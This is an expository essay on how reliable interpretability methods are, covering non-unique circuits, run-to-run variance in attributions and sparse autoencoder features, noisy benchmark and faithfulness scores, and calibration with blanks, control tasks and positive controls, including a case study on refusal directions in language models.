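*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) provides some evidence from three families of language models. The study took groups of neurons of the kind that researchers present as the cause of an answer and tested every subset of each group. More than one subset could be sufficient to produce the answer. Such alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The search covered only neurons in the reported group, so it could have missed alternatives elsewhere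 in the model.

Networks with the same behavior can have different mechanisms, and this can look like disagreement between methods. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 small recurrent networks that all track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. For each network, the paper looks for the smallest set of units that carries this information, meaning that swapping in the set's activations from another input changes the output as expected more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A method that returned a different circuit for each network could therefore be entirely correct.

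The choice of analysis adds to the uncertainty. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts Méloux and colleagues' premise, varies seven defensible choices in how researchers test a circuit, and finds that the evidence for circuits does not hold when those choices change. Ladner and Althoff's *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises a separate concern about features that researchers read from a stand-in network, such as a sparse autoencoder. It bounds how far the stand-in can depart from the model and shows that paraphrasing a sentence can replace most of the sentence's leading features.

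Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could accept any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to understand how the model works or plans to act on the parts an explanation identifies.

Suppose a behaviour needs component A together with either B or C. The circuits {A, B} and {A, C} both reproduce it perfectly, so two methods could return different circuits that each pass every test of whether they reproduce the behaviour. An engineer who relied on the first circuit and removed B to stop the behaviour would fail, because A and C would still produce it. Since more than one circuit can produce the behaviour, running either method more carefully wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

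Stricter questions do have single answers. The smallest sufficient circuit has two components, whichever circuit a method returns. A appears in every sufficient circuit, while B and C don't. Removing A stops the behaviour, but removing B alone doesn't. *Same behavior, different mechanism* takes this approach by measuring the size of the smallest set, which has one value even when several sets share that size. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that evidence may identify a class of explanations without singling out one member, and that a researcher can still report what all the members have in common.

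## How repeatable are the methods and the scores used to judge them?

Methods can also disagree because of noise. If LIME gives a feature a different score each time it runs, SHAP can't agree with all of those scores, even if both methods have the same measurand. It therefore helps to know how repeatable each method is before measuring how well the two agree.

### The ceiling on agreement

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much noise lowers a correlation:

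observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The true correlation between two methods is the one they would show if a researcher averaged each over enough runs to remove the noise. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, even two methods that measure exactly the same thing would correlate at only √(0.6 × 0.7), or 0.65. An observed correlation of 0.50 between methods with these reliabilities therefore corresponds to a true correlation of 0.50/0.65, or 0.77.

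The formula follows from the definition of a correlation, which is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Independent noise increases the standard deviations but, on average, leaves the covariance unchanged.

The correction only works if the two methods' errors are independent. If a researcher gave LIME and KernelSHAP the same random samples, their errors could be positively correlated, and the corrected correlation would be too high. The reliabilities also have to come from the same inputs as the observed correlation, since reliability depends on how much the features really differ. Rough estimates can even give impossible results, as when an observed correlation of 0.40 and two reliabilities of 0.30 give a true correlation of 1.33.

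Methods without a random step have a reliability of 1 across reruns, so noise between reruns does not limit how closely they can agree. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have no random step, so this noise cannot explain why Neely and colleagues found a tau of only 0.05 to 0.22 between them on DistilBERT.

### Splitting the variance

A single reliability figure doesn't show where the variation comes from. To find out, factories run a gauge study, in which several inspectors each measure the same parts several times. The study can show whether one inspector reads high on every part, two inspectors differ only on certain parts, or the same inspector gets a different reading of the same part each time. Psychologists use a more general version called generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It covers many sources of variation at once, such as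 raters, questions and occasions, and researchers can use the results to plan how many of each a future test needs.

In interpretability, the features correspond to the parts and the methods to the inspectors. Suppose a researcher runs each of several methods several times on a loan model, with all results in the same units, and splits a total variance of 100 as follows.

| Source | Variance | Example |
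|---|---|---|
| Real differences between features | 50 | Every method scores income above age |
| Method offset | 10 | One method scores everything a little higher |
| Method-by-feature interaction | 25 | One method scores debt unusually high on every run |
| Repeat noise | 15 | The same method scores debt differently on the next run |

If someone runs one method once and needs the amounts, the reliability is 50/100, or 0.50. If she only needs to rank the features, the offset doesn't matter because it moves them all equally, and the reliability is 50/90, or 0.56. That is also the expected correlation between two of the methods.

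Each method agrees better with itself than with another method, because the interaction is the same on every run. Two runs of one method should correlate at (50 + 25)/90, or 0.83. Dividing 0.56 by 0.83 gives a true correlation between methods of 0.67, so removing all the noise would close only a quarter of the gap between 0.56 and perfect agreement.

The researcher can also use the split to decide what to run next. Averaging ten runs of each method cuts the noise from 15 to 1.5, but raises the correlation between methods only to 0.65. Averaging single runs of five different methods cuts both the interaction and the noise to a fifth, which raises the reliability of the ranking to 50/58, or 0.86.

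The calculation counts anything the methods have in common as "real differences", including a shared mistake. The interaction isn't necessarily error, since integrated gradients and Shapley values gave the height and width of the box different scores on every run, and both methods were right. Separating the interaction from the noise requires repeat runs. With one run per method, the 25 and the 15 would appear as a single 40.

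### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP scores vary between runs because both methods use random sampling. This variation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Suppose KernelSHAP gives income an average score of 6 percentage points and debt an average of 4, and each score has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. If the errors are independent, about 24% of runs will rank debt above income. Using four times as many samples reduces that to about 8%.

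Fixing the random seed hides this noise because every run then gives identical scores. The ranking still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed, so a fair test of repeatability must vary the seed.

### Sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder is also partly random, because its weights start at random values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. Only the seed for the starting weights differed.

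An autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one used to detect it in the activations and one used to write it back. Paulo and Belrose matched features between the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if both directions gave the same match, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% for a larger autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B.

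Some features without a match were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, while its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to punctuation. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). The 75% average is much higher than 42%, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the features' decoder directions, and their autoencoders were half the size. Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller autoencoders share more features.

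Switching off the unstable features damaged GPT-2's next-word predictions much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features from different runs, however, occupied much the same region of activation space, so they weren't pure noise. Different runs can cover the same region with different sets of directions, so that individual features don't match. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, but they acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature.

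Some types of autoencoder are far more repeatable than others. The main experiment used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active at a time. Fewer than 1% of features were unstable in an older type that penalises total activity. But with a similar number of active features, the older type captured 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Longer training helped TopK only up to a point, and about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

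Two autoencoders can also work about equally well with different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by changing the amount of training data instead of the seed. They trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B's activations for 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. Even those trained on 5 million came fairly close to the reference at reconstructing activations. Yet for one common type of autoencoder, only 2.2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's standard. The share rose to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million.

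Looser standards make the match look better. At 5 million tokens, matching by detecting direction and by writing direction gave the same counterpart in the reference for 67% of features, but the average cosine between the writing directions was only 0.45. In one example from a different type of autoencoder, a feature for medical words had a similarly moderate alignment with its counterpart, which responded to mathematical expressions and code.

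These figures shouldn't be compared with 100%, since two autoencoders trained on the full data with different seeds probably wouldn't reach it either. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the feature has the same index in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely unless both had started from the same weights. Changing the seed as well might therefore lower the figures further.

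Anyone who reports that a model has a feature for deception should check that the feature also appears in a second autoencoder. Someone who only wants to reconstruct activations may not care which features are used.

### Probes and circuits

Changing the seed seems to make little difference to a probe's accuracy. A linear probe with standard regularisation has one best solution for a given training set, so the seed mainly affects which examples it trains on. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested probes limited to five features of a fixed autoencoder. Their accuracy averaged 85.2% across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Probes limited to one feature averaged 72.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. However, a probe with stable accuracy may still pick different features or a different direction each time, and rewording the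 prompts is a much bigger change than a new seed.

Circuits are more sensitive. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish between drawing a new batch of similar prompts and rewording the prompts. New batches change the circuit through sampling noise, which the researchers substantially reduced with a new search method, CEAP. Rewording changes the circuit because different templates tend to activate different circuits. In the variance split, this rewording effect would be an interaction, and averaging over more prompts with the same template wouldn't remove it. Wu and colleagues argue that it may be hard to find one circuit that explains a task in all its wordings.

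The settings of the search can matter even more. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examines methods that use gradients to estimate the importance of each connection in a model. In one task, a Llama model had to complete a range of years with a later year. Changing how results from different prompts were combined and what replaced the removed activations reduced the circuit's Jaccard overlap with the median circuit to 0.086. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 16. Changing the replacement activations is like changing a baseline. It changes the measurand, so part of the difference between the circuits is not instability.

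### Faithfulness scores

When two attribution methods disagree, researchers can test which is more faithful to the model, but a faithfulness score is also a measurement and can be as unreliable as the methods being compared.

Tomsett and colleagues investigated this in 2019 with CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They trained a network to 86% accuracy and explained its output on all 10,000 test images with four saliency methods: sensitivity (the size of the gradient), gradient × input, Deep-SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to LRP that gives no negative scores. They also included an edge detector, which any real explanation should beat because it highlights outlines without using the network.

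They tested two kinds of score. A deletion score replaces pixels one after another, in order of relevance, and averages the loss of confidence:

deletion score = (1/(L + 1)) × Σ (original confidence − confidence after k replacements)

where the sum runs over k from 1 to L. If confidence starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 over three replacements, the losses are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and the score is 1.3/4, or 0.33. A good saliency map should have a high score when the most relevant pixels go first and a low score when the least relevant go first. The other kind, the faithfulness correlation, replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the losses with the map's scores. For both kinds, Tomsett and colleagues tried replacing pixels with the average colour of the dataset and with random colours.

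They then used a check from psychological testing. They treated each image as a rater that ranked the saliency methods, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the rankings agreed, with 0 for random rankings and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the results for deletion scores after 100 replacements and for the faithfulness correlation.

| Score | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
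|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Deletion, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Even the 0.48 was partly due to the edge detector, whose rank varied less from image to image than the ranks of the real methods.

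A low alpha is a serious problem for judging a single image but not for comparing averages. If one image's ranking has a reliability of 0.10, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.92 for rankings averaged over 100 images. With 10,000 images, Tomsett and colleagues could measure each method's average score precisely. But those averages wouldn't help someone with two conflicting maps of one photograph decide which map to trust.

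They also found that the ranking of the methods depended on the order in which pixels were deleted, which testing more images wouldn't fix. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, gradient × input did best if the deleted pixels were replaced with the average colour, and Deep-SHAP did best if they were replaced with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were deleted first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, Deep-SHAP came third and gradient × input came last.

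Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, edge detectors give low scores to large blocks of plain colour, and replacing those pixels with the average colour removes little information. Second, gradient × input and Deep-SHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the prediction, and the test removed the most negative pixels first. Removing evidence against a class should raise confidence in it, but for 59% of the images confidence was already at least 0.99 and could hardly rise. On images with confidence of 0.8 or less, gradient × input and Deep-SHAP both did better than random deletion.

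The scores also agreed poorly with each other. Across images, the correlation between the faithfulness correlation and the most-relevant-first score ranged from 0.00 for Deep-SHAP to 0.34 for sensitivity. The two deletion scores correlated more strongly, at up to 0.77, but this isn't agreement, because a good map should score high on one and low on the other. The model probably loses confidence easily on some photographs, whichever pixels are removed first. The most-relevant-first scores of the four saliency methods were also correlated across images, with averages of 0.47 to 0.67. A deletion score therefore seems to depend partly on how easily the model loses confidence on an image, as well as on how good the map is.

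Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network and presented their results as an illustration. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 14 quality scores and eight datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to full-size photographs. The 2022 preprint used 14 attribution methods and 256 correctly classified images per dataset, and the published version added more methods.

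The main findings held up. Most scores ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image, especially outside the two simplest datasets, and most pairs of different scores had low correlations. The best method also depended on the dataset. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Deep-SHAP did better than DeepLIFT, which needs much less computation, on 60% to 80% of images by most scores, but on handwritten digits DeepLIFT did better on most images. A developer therefore can't choose a method from someone else's benchmark and assume it will do best on her own data.

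Gevaert and colleagues, though, reached the opposite conclusion about deletion order. They found strong negative correlations between most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first scores and recommend calculating only one. By their definitions, a good map scores low on one and high on the other, so a negative correlation suggests that the two orders usually give the same maps good scores. The results may differ because Gevaert and colleagues measured the network's raw class scores, which can keep rising, whereas Tomsett and colleagues used probabilities, which can't go above 1.

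Gevaert and colleagues also measured how much a score varies solely because the same calculation is repeated. They calculated Sensitivity-n 100 times for each of 256 images. This score is calculated by removing random sets of pixels and checking whether the drop in the model's output matches the total attribution of those pixels. On large photographs, this noise made up a much larger share of the variance than for a version that removes whole regions. A 224 × 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, so 100 random sets cover very few of the possible combinations. Dividing the photograph into regions leaves far fewer combinations to sample.

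### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually compare sparse autoencoders with SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin ran six of its tests five times each on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, so any variation in a score came from the test. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the smallest difference in score between two autoencoders, each tested once, that would be reliable at the 95% level. This difference is 3.93 times the standard deviation, a multiplier that allows for noise in both scores and for having only five runs.

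| Test | What it checks | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features, 113 datasets | Whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description predicts when a feature activates | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature, 5 datasets | Whether a single feature is enough | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
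| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | Whether switching off features removes a bias from a probe | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Whether switching off features harms one probe and spares others | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For the last test, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. The first three tests are precise enough for many comparisons of fixed autoencoders, but a researcher comparing designs also has to account for random variation between training runs.

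Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each and tested ten snapshots of every run. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine measures, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds. A study that trained each variant only once could therefore have picked a different best design depending on the seed.

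The tests agreed more when the autoencoders differed more. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.44 for a set of very different autoencoders and 0.08 for the four similar variants. The blood-pressure monitor was likewise less reliable among athletes because their blood pressures differed less. Unfortunately, most progress in autoencoder design comes from comparing similar variants.

Repeatability alone doesn't make a test valid. Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with known features and added a perfect one that returned those features exactly. On the spurious correlation removal test, with its standard setting of 10 features, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. With 500 features, autoencoders whose features matched the true ones more closely tended to score worse (correlation −0.64). Averaging more runs would make these scores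 more precise but wouldn't correct the error. Sparse probing scores reflected how well the features matched much better, with correlations of up to 0.87.

### Scores for automated interpretability

Autoencoders have too many features for people to interpret by hand, so researchers often ask one language model to describe a feature from text that activates it. Another model then uses the description to predict where the feature activates, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these scores depend on the features or on how researchers set up the procedure.

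The researchers aimed for about 250 features per experiment from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and used four scores. Simulation predicts how strongly each token activates the feature. Detection predicts which passages activate it, and fuzzing checks whether marked tokens are the ones that activate it. Purity checks whether the strongest activations all fit the description. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description and the wording of the description. For each change, they calculated the intraclass correlation of the features' scores. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M.

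| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Drawing new examples from the same texts should not change how interpretable a feature is, yet the simulation and purity scores had almost no reliability across draws. Detection and fuzzing had reliabilities of 0.18 and 0.35, so by the ceiling formula they would correlate at no more than about 0.25 even if they measured exactly the same property. Raising detection's reliability to 0.75 would require averaging about 14 draws, according to the Spearman–Brown formula.

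The low reliability figures for a new collection of texts are harder to interpret, because the change may reflect the feature itself. For example, a feature for programming code may be easier to describe from code than from Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between two general collections of web text, where this explanation is much less plausible.

Scores also varied more with choices about the procedure than with the type of autoencoder. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The type of autoencoder mattered most for detection scores on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 11% of the variance and the collection of texts for 50%. These percentages are approximate because the researchers did not test every combination of choices. Even so, if two papers use different texts or examples, a difference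 between their scores is weak evidence that one autoencoder is more interpretable than the other.

Chanin's standard deviation of 0.004 for automated interpretability doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because it describes the average over many features. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that averages were fairly steady. For example, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections of text, even though the scores of individual features moved up and down. For three of the four scores, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as random lists would, or less. An average score can therefore be good enough for comparing two autoencoders under identical conditions even if it is useless for choosing which features to study.

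Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with several random draws before relying on the scores. They suggest an intraclass correlation of at least 0.5 and a Jaccard overlap between top lists of at least twice the chance level. The second threshold is very lenient. With 250 features, two random top-ten lists share 0.4 features on average, so two lists that share only one feature would pass.

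## How can a method be calibrated when the right answer is unknown?

Repeating a measurement won't reveal an error that is the same every time. Laboratories look for such errors by measuring samples whose contents they already know. Nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary large language model, but researchers can build models whose right answers they know. They can also check for false positives by applying a method where there is nothing to find.

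### How laboratories calibrate

A hospital laboratory that measures lead in patients' blood can check its instrument with a reference material, a sample with a certified concentration and a stated uncertainty. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs*, examined three such materials made from human blood. One contains 182 ± 11 micrograms of lead per litre. If the hospital's instrument reads 210 for that sample, the difference of 28 is larger than the reference's uncertainty, so the instrument probably reads high.

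The laboratory also measures blanks, which contain no lead. Even a blank rarely gives a reading of exactly zero, so the laboratory measures 10 to 20 of them and works out the highest reading to expect when there is nothing to find. *Standard Operating Procedure to Optimize Resazurin-Based Viability Assays* gives the formula:

limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × standard deviation of blanks

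If the noise follows a bell curve, 95% of blanks read below this limit. A sample with only a trace of lead may read below it too, so the smallest amount that the instrument can reliably detect is higher. *Development of a candidate reference method* calculates it as

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × standard deviation of a weak sample

The same arithmetic works for a probe. Suppose a researcher shuffles the labels 20 times and the probe's accuracy averages 52%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The limit of blank is 55.3%. If accuracy varies by 3 points on models with a weak planted signal, the limit of detection is 60.2%. An accuracy of 54% on a new model then doesn't show whether the information is present, because either shuffled labels or a weak signal could easily give that reading.

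With each batch of patients' samples, the laboratory also runs a positive control, a sample known to contain lead. If the control reads like a blank, the laboratory discards the whole batch, including the reassuring results. Finally, an outside organiser sends portions of one sample to many laboratories. According to *Practical considerations on redesigning internal quality control process*, this can expose differences in calibration, precision and working practices.

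| Laboratory practice | Nearest counterpart in interpretability | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reference material | Model with a built-in mechanism or behaviour | Evidence that results carry over to natural models |
| Blank | Untrained network, shuffled labels, random directions | Routine use |
| Positive control | Feature or direction that researchers know is present | Routine use |
| Detection limit | Smallest effect the method would reliably find | Most papers that report finding nothing don't give one |
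| Comparison between laboratories | Several teams auditing one model without knowing the answer | A regular programme |
| Stated uncertainty | Size of the method's errors on reference models | A standard way to attach it to a result on a new model |

### Randomised networks

An untrained network can serve as a blank because it has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used this idea to test saliency methods on image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, one layer at a time from the output back, and compared each new saliency map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

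Gradient saliency passed both tests because its maps changed substantially, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it passes back through each ReLU unit, failed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector and stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Their sharp outlines might have convinced a developer even though a network that had learned nothing would have produced much the same maps.

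For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on whether the rank correlation was computed on absolute or signed scores. Both methods multiply by the input, so a bird in one photograph remained visible after the researchers had randomised several layers, and the correlation of absolute scores stayed high. The correlation of signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

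Passing the test only shows that a method responds to the weights, so a method that used them to generate meaningless numbers would pass too. Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network, so guided backpropagation passed. These images are also a positive control, since the researchers knew which object each network had to use.

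The same kind of blank later exposed a problem with scores for sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test. The randomised version scored lower for the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models got bigger, and for the largest model the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped.

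Heap and colleagues also tried a different blank. They kept the trained weights but replaced each word's embedding with fresh random noise every time the word appeared. The scores fell close to chance. Fuzzing can therefore distinguish structured activations from noise, but it can't show whether the structure comes from training. Features from the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. If a feature responds only to "Tuesday", the description "the word Tuesday" is correct and should score highly, but the score isn't evidence that the model has learned anything.

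The models did differ on another measure, the range of tokens that features responded to. Features in later layers responded to a wider range in the trained models, but still to only a few tokens in the randomised ones. A blank should contain everything except what the method is supposed to find, so a search for learned features needs the randomised weights rather than the noise as its blank.

### Control tasks for probes

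Probes need a different kind of blank because they learn from labelled examples. A flexible probe can learn a task by itself, even if the model has done little of the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving each word an arbitrary label. Their real task was to identify parts of speech. In the control task, every "dog" might count as a verb and every "ran" as an adjective. The language model has no reason to represent these labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define

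selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise arbitrary labels nearly as well as it identifies parts of speech. On a harder task, identifying which word each word in a sentence depends on, a probe of this type scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the arbitrary ones.

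Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

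*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. The criticism is fair, because low selectivity shows that a probe could have reached a good score by memorising, not that it did so on the real task.

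Recent work still uses control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising where in the chain a state came from. The paper adapts control tasks to address this problem.

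One of the paper's controls gives every state at a given position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position predicts the labels as well as before, but nothing else about a state predicts them. All 50 real probes beat this second control, so position can't fully explain their accuracy. The average margin was 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

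### Maps that fit an untrained network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether a tiny network was running a particular algorithm by swapping activations between inputs. In larger networks, one step of an algorithm may be spread across many units, so researchers first train an alignment map, usually a linear one. The map converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, in which one block of numbers is supposed to represent one variable in the algorithm. The researchers swap that block between two inputs, convert the coordinates back into activations, and count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

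Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tried more flexible maps. Their main language task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the book to", where the answer is "Anna". With a flexible map, Pythia models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of the swaps, even though they could not do the task. In a separate test on a yes-or-no task, the best maps reached over 80% on a small network with random weights, which could not do its task either.

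They also prove that a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

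Roughly, if the activations still identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can use them to look up what the swap should do. The proof doesn't guarantee that researchers could learn such a map from limited data. But in the experiments, the maps worked on examples they hadn't been trained on, even for networks that didn't satisfy the fifth assumption.

Linear maps matched almost perfectly only on the fully trained model, so they are much better at avoiding false positives. However, they could miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. An untrained network does provide an upper limit on flexibility, because if a type of map also succeeds there, its success on a trained network doesn't show what training produced. Researchers need a positive control to find out what a stricter map misses.

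### When a positive control fails

Reblitz-Richardson documents six faulty measurements from a research programme on how language models refuse requests and represent moral concepts.

One measurement was meant to show whether the direction in activation space associated with refusal overlaps with directions associated with moral content. The score is the share of a direction's length, from 0 to 1, that lies within a three-dimensional space of moral directions. A low score for refusal would suggest that the two are separate.

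As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson held out known moral directions one at a time and measured how much each overlapped with the space formed by the rest. At the token that determines whether OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refuses, the held-out directions scored 0.40 to 0.47. Of the random directions used as a null control, which vary in the same way as the model's activations, 5% scored above 0.557. The method couldn't distinguish a moral direction from a random one at that token, so a low score for refusal would have been uninformative.

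The method failed because the activations at that token vary in only a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances along each of the main directions of variation. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while one large variance and three tiny ones give a ratio close to 1. At this token the ratio was 14.7. In a space with about 15 dimensions, a typical random direction has around √(3/14.7), or 0.45, of its length inside any three-dimensional part of it, which is about what the moral directions scored. In a space with 3,000 dimensions the figure would be about 0.03, and a score of 0.45 would stand out.

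Another measurement divided the model's movement along the refusal direction among its components. The contributions should have added up to the true total, but they added up to 3.05 times that. OLMo rescales the output of each block before adding it to the running total, and the calculation had left out this step. Including it brought the sum to 0.9999 times the true total and raised the share of one type of component from 0.23 to 0.384. The programme's automatic check had missed the error because it only required the ratio to be at least 0.90. The new check also rejects ratios above 1.10. Even when the sum is correct, the individual shares may be wrong.

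A third measurement, which compared how strongly a model's refusal responded to adding harmful content and to removing it, gave different results at different layers. At layer 16, the asymmetry was +0.82 for a Llama model and −0.20 for OLMo. It seemed that adding harmful content could trigger refusal in Llama but removing it had little effect. But removing it did have a consistent effect on Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14, which suggests that refusal was already determined by layer 16. At layer 12, the asymmetry was −0.28 for Llama, with a confidence interval that included zero, and −0.54 for OLMo. The gap between the models was 0.26 there, compared with 1.03 at layer 16.

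Reblitz-Richardson draws four rules from these failures:

1. Calibrate the method against known cases, including both null and positive controls.
2. Check a chaotic result against another outcome that the same intervention should change.
3. Before running an experiment, calculate whether it could detect the effect.
4. Report how deep in the model a measurement was taken, relative to the point where the model commits to its decision.

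The second rule comes from an experiment that swapped content between harmful and harmless requests. On Llama, the swap changed the model's moral judgement consistently, so the swap was working. Its effect on refusal was erratic, which on its own would have suggested a broken method. Llama was already refusing 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, so refusal had little room to increase. Because of the third rule, the programme did not repeat this experiment with more examples. An important ratio had a confidence interval from −2.3 to 4.9, and the calculation showed that no practical number of examples would narrow it enough.

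The rules are sensible, but the evidence for them is narrow. All six failures come from one research programme that used four models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of those models. The list also includes only errors that someone caught, so it can't show how many errors the rules would miss. Its researchers found one mistake in their own published work by rereading the paper afresh, not by applying the rules.

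A check can also reject a sound measurement. The participation ratio alone would have ruled out one position in GPT-OSS-20B, even though the positive control scored 0.53, above the null of 0.48. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the comparison between the positive control and the null as decisive.

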